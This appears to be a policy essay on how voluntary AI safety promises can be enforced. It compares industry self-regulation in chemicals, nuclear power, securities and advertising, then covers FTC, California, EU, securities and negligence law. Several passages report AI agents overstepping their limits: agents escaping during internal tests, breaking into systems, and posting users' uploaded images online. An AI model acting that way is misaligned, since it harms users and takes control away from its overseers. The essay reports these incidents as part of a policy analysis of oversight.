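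When Responsible Care began, its members were dirtier than other companies in the same lines of business, and they then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that method estimates the programme's effect only from the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The evidence therefore gives no sign that Responsible Care improved its members' performance, though it doesn't establish that the programme made it worse.

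Total toxic emissions from the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could have truthfully reported large reductions. Only the comparison with non-members showed that membership had made no measurable difference. The same caution applies to claims about the 2023 White House commitments.

King and Lenox acknowledged that members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. They also acknowledged that the study didn't measure other things the codes covered, such as preparing for emergencies.

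Their explanation is that a code without sanctions attracts companies that want the reputation it gives them without doing the work it requires. Membership makes careful and careless companies look alike, which gives the careless ones some protection from critics. They also point out that fishermen who limit their catch are protecting the fish they live on, whereas the chemical companies were protecting their shared reputation. An association can improve a reputation by changing public opinion without reducing pollution.

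The industry later added outside checks. In 2002 its representative told the student newspaper The Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and introduced a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King argues that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and that his work with Lenox helped improve Responsible Care.

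That is a reason to expect certification to help, but it doesn't show that factories became cleaner. An auditor can certify that a company has a plan for reducing waste even if its waste stays the same. The Accord's auditors could face the same problem if they check developers against minimum standards that the developers wrote.

### Nuclear power: inspectors backed by a regulator

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Public support for nuclear energy fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, according to *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, a Live Science opinion piece by the management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj. That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to improve how companies ran their plants.

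INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other power companies. The inspectors watch people work, compare what they see with written objectives and earlier findings, and present the results to the company's chief executive. They also give the plant an overall rating, with 5 the lowest, and make extra visits to plants that do badly. Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how INPO gathered the industry's chief executives and showed them one another's ratings.

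The insurer also sees the ratings. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited required Philadelphia Electric, as a condition of cover, to show it INPO's report on each of its reactors. An insurer with these reports can charge a badly run plant more or decline to cover it, but AI insurers have no comparable reports.

INPO's methods met their hardest test at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant run by Philadelphia Electric. The details come from a letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's board in January 1988. Austin, a senior executive at the company, forwarded the letter to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC (Austin 1988).

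INPO's inspectors found in December 1984 that the plant was getting worse. A year later they put it in the lowest category, and Pate told the chief executive that the plant's standards were "unacceptably low". Managers responded defensively. The plant's rating rose by one category in the autumn of 1986, and that November the NRC's chairman met the chief executive privately to express his own concern.

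Meanwhile, operators were sleeping on duty. Late in 1986 the company had hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control-room shifts more professional. The engineers told the company's managers about the operators' behaviour and, when that changed nothing, told the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both working reactors to shut down, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* recounts.

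The shutdown didn't fix the plant quickly. INPO inspected it again that September and put it back in the lowest category. The same month, the NRC's chairman gave the executives what a spokesman called "the strongest tongue-lashing" he had ever heard the chairman give, according to Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987).

In December INPO asked the company for its internal investigation. The company refused at first, but gave in when Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts. Staff had described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

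Pate's letter told the board that the company had removed operators and plant managers from their jobs, but that nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held accountable. He asked the company to send copies to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin replied that the leadership accepted full responsibility, had hired 29 people from outside and was looking for an outsider to lead its nuclear operations. The NRC voted to let the plant restart in April 1989 (Los Angeles Times, *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*), after what the company described as radical changes.

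INPO correctly identified the plant's management problems more than two years before the shutdown, which no outsider working from public documents could have done. But its private warnings changed little until the government closed the plant, and the decisive evidence came from six contractors who were in the room every day. An embedded evaluator at an AI developer could likewise see that a safety team is badly run and still miss its worst conduct.

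Rees judged the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox agree but attribute much of that success to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They add that INPO twice chose to share its assessment of a plant with the NRC, and that one of these cases ended in a shutdown. Since the NRC was regulating the same plants throughout, nobody can say precisely how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

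### Securities: expulsion and the right to appeal

FINRA, the model for Hassabis's proposed AI body, has much stronger powers. A disciplinary case against a brokerage firm normally goes through these stages:

1. Complaint: FINRA's enforcement staff investigate, perhaps after a customer has complained, and file formal charges.
2. Hearing: a panel made up of a FINRA hearing officer and, usually, two people from the industry hears both sides and decides.
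3. Appeal: either side can go to the National Adjudicatory Council, FINRA's internal appeal body.
4. Government review: the firm can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA, to review the outcome. After that it can go to a federal appeals court.

Many cases end in a settlement before a hearing. The order of the stages matters most when FINRA wants to expel a firm. As Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains, virtually every firm that trades securities must belong to FINRA, so expulsion puts a firm out of business.

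Alpine Securities challenged this power. FINRA sanctioned the firm in 2022 for violating its rules, according to The National Law Review's *Alpine v. FINRA Big News* (2024), and later began a faster proceeding to expel it. A federal court declined Alpine's request to step in, but on 22 November 2024 an appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel the firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the deadline for seeking review had passed (Stradley Ronon, *D.C. Circuit Ruling*).

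The judges relied on the private nondelegation doctrine, under which a private body may not exercise government power unless a government agency has the final say. They treated expulsion differently from other penalties because an expelled firm must close its securities business at once, and a later victory at the SEC can't undo that, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. The ruling was preliminary and narrow. The court let FINRA's expedited proceeding continue, according to Wood Smith Henning & Berman's *Challenging FINRA's Authority*.

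Alpine sought broader relief from the Supreme Court, which declined in 2025 to hear the case. FINRA therefore keeps its structure but must give the SEC time to review an expulsion before it takes effect (Carlton Fields' *US Supreme Court Denies Alpine's Petition Challenging Constitutionality of FINRA Enforcement*).

An AI body that could keep a model off the US market would probably face the same constitutional challenge. Congress would have to give some agency the final say, and that agency would need enough expertise to disagree with the body it was reviewing. A purely private association of developers avoids that challenge because it exercises no government power, but for the same reason it can't keep a model off the market.

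Compulsory membership also makes FINRA's effect hard to measure. King and Lenox could compare chemical companies inside and outside Responsible Care, but almost no securities firms are outside FINRA.

The Council on Foreign Relations raises two further difficulties with copying FINRA. First, critics worry that the interests of FINRA's public board members can shift over time and pull the board away from the public's priorities, even though public members outnumber industry members. Second, a hearing panel can check records of a broker's trades against a rule, but there is no settled science for assessing frontier models, and a certificate may describe a system that its developer has since changed.

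### Advertising: competitors bring the cases

The advertising industry founded NAD in 1971, when it faced calls for government regulation. NAD is now part of the nonprofit BBB National Programs, and taking part is voluntary. Any company, consumer or campaign group can challenge a national advertisement. A competitor does it like this:

1. It files a complaint online that identifies the claims, explains why they mislead and attaches any evidence. It also pays a fee that depends on its revenue.
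2. It chooses a track. NAD decides simple disputes about a single issue within 20 business days. In other cases it rules 20 or 30 business days after its last meeting with the parties.
3. The advertiser has to support its claims, and NAD decides whether it should keep, change or drop them.
4. Either side can seek an appeal before a panel of five people from advertisers, agencies and universities.
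5. If the advertiser won't take part or won't comply, NAD refers the case to regulators, usually the FTC, and announces that it has done so.

The process is effective only if advertisers worry about its last step, referral to regulators and platforms. In May 2026 NAD ruled on a food supplement whose label listed "8,457MG" per capsule, which consumers could take for the amount of NAD+, the featured ingredient. Each capsule contained 150 mg of NAD+. The seller, Iron Rock, never confirmed that it would comply, so NAD referred it to state attorneys general and to the platforms that had carried the advertisements, according to NutraIngredients' *National Advertising Division refers Iron Rock NAD+ claims to regulators* (2026).

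Larger companies refuse too. Frankfurt Kurnit's *NAD to FTC What Next* reports that LG appealed a ruling, withdrew the appeal, and tried to have the case reopened with new evidence. NAD declined, and the dispute went to the FTC. The a2 Milk Company refused to take part at all.

The law firm Olshan's article *NAD Expands Its Referral Processes to Include Attorneys General* gives a "reported" compliance rate of 97%. NAD's own annual report, BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2024* (2025), is vaguer, reporting only that "a high percentage" of advertisers take part and comply.

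NAD closed 143 cases in 2025, 106 of them brought by competitors, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026). Twelve carry the code RTG, which appears to mean "referred to government". That is about 8%, well above the 3% implied by the previous year's 97% rate. However, BBB National Programs' *FTC Stats On NAD Referrals* (2019) notes that only a few referrals involve companies that took part and then rejected the result, so the 97% may leave out companies that never took part.

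Neither figure measures how honest advertising is. An advertiser can run a misleading campaign for months, lose, drop the claim and count as compliant.

The FTC's interest also varies. It received 50 referrals from NAD between January 2011 and August 2016, with very mixed outcomes, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Associate Director for Advertising Practices Elucidates the Commission's Handling of Referrals*. Jennifer Adams, a lawyer who spoke to NutraIngredients about the Iron Rock case, said there had recently been a "noted lack of action" on referrals and that companies now considered this when deciding whether to take part. NAD's referrals to the FTC averaged five a year from 2021 to 2024 but reached nine in 2024, before the twelve government referrals of 2025. These numbers are consistent with Adams's account but too small to prove that advertisers have become bolder.

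NAD already reviews AI companies' advertisements. In 2025 it examined claims about Apple Intelligence and Microsoft 365 Copilot, and in both cases accepted some and recommended changes to others. Its rules cover claims on any website that promotes a product for sale. A rival could therefore challenge a developer that advertised its model as independently tested for safety, without any new institution. Those rules would be harder to apply to a safety framework written for policymakers.

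### Which lessons carry over to AI

Small groups can police themselves more easily, because one or two members may care enough about the outcome to do most of the policing. The Accord has six signatories, far fewer than Responsible Care had. But King and Lenox also note that government regulation limited economic competition between nuclear companies. A power company therefore lost little by helping another run its reactors better, whereas a frontier developer that taught a rival to monitor its agents cheaply would help that rival catch up.

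AI developers' conduct is also harder to see. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law already required factories to report their emissions, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. Advertisements are public by definition. Bhardwaj concedes that nuclear material is easier to count than algorithms and that nuclear plants are harder to hide than model weights. Researchers can't compare AI developers that made a promise with those that didn't until developers publish comparable figures, such as how often their agents enter systems without permission.

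The visibility of violations also affects which enforcement model suits a promise. NAD's fast track would suit a simple dispute like the one over xAI's missed deadline, while the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex would need something closer to INPO's inspectors.

AI developers share a reputation, as Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus. Chemical companies did too, but King and Lenox found no measurable improvement from the industry's code. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists free riding among the dangers of self-regulation, since each company is tempted to leave the effort to the others.

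The larger difference between Responsible Care and INPO was that INPO had a regulator, the NRC, behind it. Bhardwaj, who favours self-regulation for AI, thinks it works only inside a wider system of verification and public authority. The Peach Bottom case supports this view, since the plant's operator had ignored INPO for years before the NRC acted. NAD's recent search for other regulators suggests that regulators also have to use their authority from time to time, or companies stop fearing it.

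## When the law enforces a voluntary promise

Advertisers take referrals to regulators seriously because regulators can enforce laws. No general law makes it illegal for an AI developer to break a promise to the public. But a broken promise can help prove illegal conduct, such as misleading customers, and some recent laws directly address developers' own safety policies.

| Legal route | How the promise matters | Who can bring the case | Main consequence |
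|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | It misled consumers | The FTC | An order, with penalties for violating it |
| California's SB 53 | The developer didn't follow its own published framework | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| The EU's AI Act | Keeping it helps to show that the developer met a legal duty | The European Commission, through its AI Office | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
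| Securities law | It misled investors, who lost money | Investors, or the SEC | Damages or penalties |
| Negligence law | It is evidence of what reasonable care requires | Whoever suffered the harm | Damages |

### Deception under federal law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". To prove deception, the FTC has to establish three things:

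1. The company said, implied or left out something in a way that was likely to mislead people.
2. Consumers acting reasonably would have misunderstood.
3. The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what they bought or did.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. A company must also have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, as the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) explains in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*.

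The FTC has enforced voluntary promises this way since the 1990s, especially promises about privacy. In 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then allowing others to see it. Facebook settled and accepted an order not to misrepresent its privacy practices. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating that order.

The $5 billion came only at the second stage, as is typical. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception under section 5. Instead it seeks an order, which often lasts 20 years and requires regular outside assessments. If the company violates the order, it can be fined about $53,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation can count separately. Such an order against an AI developer would be much stronger than the Accord, but the developer would usually pay no fine for the broken promise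 that led to it.

Safety promises are harder to fit into section 5 than privacy promises. A business customer may buy a product because a sales presentation says the developer's agents run in "isolated" environments, and the FTC can check whether that claim was true. But somebody who pays for a chatbot has probably never read the developer's safety framework. A promise to limit who can copy the model's weights mostly protects other people, so the FTC would struggle to show that it affected the customer's decision.

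A company deceives people with a promise about the future if it never intended to keep the promise, or if it goes on advertising it after abandoning it. A company that changes its mind and announces the change isn't deceiving people in either of these ways. Anthropic publicly withdrew its pause pledge, so anyone who became a customer afterwards would find it hard to claim that the old pledge had misled them.

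The FTC can also allege unfairness, which doesn't require a promise. It must show that consumers suffered or were likely to suffer a substantial injury, that they couldn't reasonably avoid it, and that benefits to consumers or competition didn't outweigh it. General fear of advanced AI isn't enough. One incident OpenAI disclosed comes closer to meeting this test because it involved the company's own customers. Brinsa reports that OpenAI's agents took 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded and posted them to image-hosting sites as unlisted links. The FTC would still have to show how much this harmed the users.

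### The FTC's investigation of AI developers

The FTC disclosed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating AI developers over possible harm to consumers. The companies had signed the Accord one day earlier, according to Ruberry (2026) in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*. The investigation had begun in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, so the Accord can't have prompted it.

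On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC would need the marketing materials for a deception case, though asking for them doesn't mean it will bring one. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October and had sent similar demands to people at other, unnamed AI companies.

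OpenAI promised to cooperate constructively, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Anthropic told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models. No complaint or settlement had been reported by early December, and the investigation does not itself establish that either company broke the law.

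Only two of the FTC's five commissioner seats were filled at the time. *Senate Commerce Committee Questions Federal Trade Commission Nominee* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Christopher Mufarrige, who runs the agency's consumer-protection bureau, had a Senate hearing on 1 December for one of the empty seats.

The agency's independence is a larger concern. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the administration's AI task force, which set the Accord's December and January deadlines, so he helps lead both the body that negotiates with the companies and the agency that might take them to court. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likes the idea of a public promise that the FTC can enforce, but points out that nobody has said what sanctions the government may impose or whether a good audit protects a company from a lawsuit. It worries that this leaves the government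 free to punish companies with little justification.

The investigation may also affect embedded evaluators. According to Brinsa, the FTC plans to request information from METR, which has worked inside both companies. This could give the agency much better evidence than public documents would. But a developer that expects a regulator to read its evaluator's notes may be less willing to give the evaluator access.

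Accusers can also use state consumer-protection laws, which often allow penalties for a first violation. California, for example, can seek up to $2,500 per violation under its unfair competition law. On 14 October a group of eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of ChatGPT. No court has ruled on their claims.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, which came into force in January 2026, avoids the main difficulty with section 5, because the state doesn't have to prove that a developer misled a consumer. Its strictest rules apply to "large" frontier developers, which have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies have four main duties concerning their promises:

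1. They must publish a safety framework that covers certain subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, and risks from using models internally.
2. They must follow it.
3. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.
4. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, how they manage those risks, or whether they follow the framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

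Under the second duty, a court can judge whether a company followed its own policy, so the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex could have gone to court. A company can still change its policy before acting, as long as the policy covers the required subjects.

Only the attorney general can sue over a breach of the framework. A rival or a watchdog can send him evidence but can't make him act. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes. A court might count several violations in one case, and the embarrassment could hurt the company more than the fine, but the fine alone is unlikely to deter a company that expects to gain much from a breach.

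A large developer violates SB 53 if it fails to follow its framework. The law also bars the company from retaliating against employees who report this, provided they work on the most serious safety risks. If it retaliates, they can sue it themselves.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a higher maximum penalty, $3 million for repeat violations, and creates a dedicated office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Staff who read these frameworks full time may notice a breach that a busy attorney general would miss. California has become the first state to pass a law on audit standards, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*. Such standards could eventually make it easier to judge the auditors that developers hire under the Accord.

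### The EU's optional code

The EU combines a voluntary code with compulsory duties. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The law presumes a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025).

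The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes how a developer can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign still has the same duties and must show the EU's AI Office that it meets them another way. By contrast, a developer that doesn't sign the Accord has no duties under it.

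A signatory that departs from the Code doesn't automatically break the law either, because it may have met the underlying duty in another way. But the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, uses the Code to check whether signatories comply. It can demand documents and test models, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines. A developer with annual sales of $50 billion, roughly what OpenAI was reportedly earning in October, could be fined up to $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

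In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the summer's break-ins, including whether they had affected EU-based organisations. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing unnamed sources quoted by Bloomberg, reports that the Commission may open formal investigations in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the answers.

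The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act has exemptions for research and the agents escaped during internal tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly. A European ruling would help establish how far legal duties apply to unreleased models, a question the Accord's signatories left to their own judgement.

### Investors and people who suffer harm

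Investors can sue a company that misled them about safety. They normally have to prove that it made a false or misleading statement about something important, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money as a result. People who bought shares relying on a misleading prospectus generally don't have to prove that the company acted knowingly. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 therefore created many new potential plaintiffs.

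Investors have recovered money before over a company's statements about safety. In 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Shareholders sued, alleging that Massey had misled them about its safety record while calling safety its first priority. The company's new owner settled for $265 million.

AI developers have some protection, because courts often dismiss vague statements as "puffery" that no sensible investor would rely on. A promise of "robust" controls might count as puffery, but a claim that two people must approve every copy of the weights would not. Anthropic also warned investors about risks at great length, but warnings help less if a company describes something as a mere possibility after it has already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let Facebook's shareholders proceed with a claim that the company had done this with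 the misuse of users' data.

Damages in these cases compensate shareholders for what they lost when the share price fell. If a breach endangers the public but doesn't lower the share price, there may be no loss to compensate.

People who suffer direct harm can sue for negligence instead. If a developer's agent broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the damage. It could cite the Accord as evidence of what six leading developers consider reasonable. Cato suggests that courts might eventually apply the same standard to companies that never signed, though this would have to happen slowly, through lawsuits.

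A developer could answer that it did everything the Accord describes, which would help but wouldn't be a complete defence. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court found tugboat owners at fault for not having working radio receivers, even though most tugs had none at the time, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. A court could likewise decide that the whole AI industry's standard was too low.

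Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force" through negligence law. This slightly overstates the case, because a standard is usually only evidence. Courts also tend to treat a company's violation of its own policy as evidence of carelessness rather than proof. If every violation proved negligence, a company with strict rules could be worse off than one with none.

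### Whether enforceable promises become weaker

A company that can be sued for breaking its framework has a reason to write "may" instead of "will". If this happens often, a law like SB 53 could make safety promises enforceable but lead companies to weaken them until they require very little.

The timing supports this objection only weakly. OpenAI added its adjustment clause in April 2025, and Anthropic loosened its policy that May, months before California's governor signed SB 53 in September. Anthropic removed its pause pledge in February 2026, soon after the law took effect, but cited competition as the reason. Lawyers may also have preferred a looser text, though no public evidence shows that they influenced the decision.

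Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a legal compliance document separate from their older safety policy. A company with two documents could make its boldest promises in the one that is harder to enforce.

However, the legal document can still contain specific promises. OpenAI's included a promise to rate models in four risk categories, which was specific enough for The Midas Project to accuse the company of breaking it. SB 53's ban on misleading statements also applies outside the framework, so a company isn't completely free to exaggerate in a second document.

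A researcher could test the objection by comparing how frameworks changed after January 2026 at companies above and below the $500 million revenue threshold. If only the larger companies replaced firm commitments with vague ones, the law would be a likely cause.

Even if promises get weaker, the public may gain. Suppose, for illustration, that one promise would cut a risk by 50% but has a 40% chance of being kept. On average, it cuts the risk by 20%. A weaker promise that would cut the risk by 30% and has a 90% chance of being kept cuts it by 27% on average.

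### Promises or mandates

Amodei thinks the law should go further and require the safeguards themselves. In November 2026 he welcomed the Accord but argued that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He proposes that government agencies or licensed outsiders carry out compulsory tests. He also wrote that existing liability should continue even for companies that comply, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

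Amodei's argument is strongest on coverage. Cato points out that a new frontier developer could decline to follow the Accord, whereas a statute would apply to it from the start. But companies may still break the law, so somebody has to detect violations and bring cases. American law also has limited power over developers in China, which is partly why Amodei wants tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment.

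David Karpf, a critic of Amodei, agrees that outside monitoring needs government force. Amodei had compared evaluators to bank examiners. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank regulators have an effect only because serious penalties back them up. He also doubts that the AI industry can be trusted to restrain itself, and notes that Amodei didn't delay Anthropic's stock market listing despite his concerns.

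David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks the rules Anthropic wants would favour large incumbents. In September, according to *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026), he told Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down, saying the leading developers needed nobody's permission. In October he criticised a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would regulate models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what he said leading models use.

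Sacks returned to that threshold on 30 November, in his reply to Amodei's essay. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the costs would fall on smaller developers and could give better-funded ones an advantage. A company with thousands of employees can hire a compliance department more easily than a start-up can. OhmyNews quotes him as adding that a start-up that only adapted an open model of this size would presumably face the same rules. He called the bill obvious regulatory capture, meaning that a company was using regulation to keep competitors out.

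Much of this objection concerns the threshold. Sacks himself wrote in October that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Congress could use a higher limit and a revenue test, as California did, though Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute whether revenue tests spare them the extra work. Congress would also have to update a fixed computing limit, because it would cover more companies as computing gets cheaper.

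Sacks also says existing laws would punish companies that neglect security. According to The News International, safety advocates reply that those laws apply only after the damage is done. That delay matters most when a disaster is too large for the responsible company to pay for.

A bill announced by Representative Sam Liccardo of California offers a compromise. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would define the industry's best practices for each type of risk and raise the standard as those practices improved. Meeting the standard would be optional, but a developer whose model met it would be protected from liability under state law for that type of risk. This would reward developers for exceeding the minimum, but a developer whose carelessness caused harm could avoid a state lawsuit if its model met the standard. Amodei's proposal would not allow this, because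 it holds that compliance shouldn't excuse carelessness.
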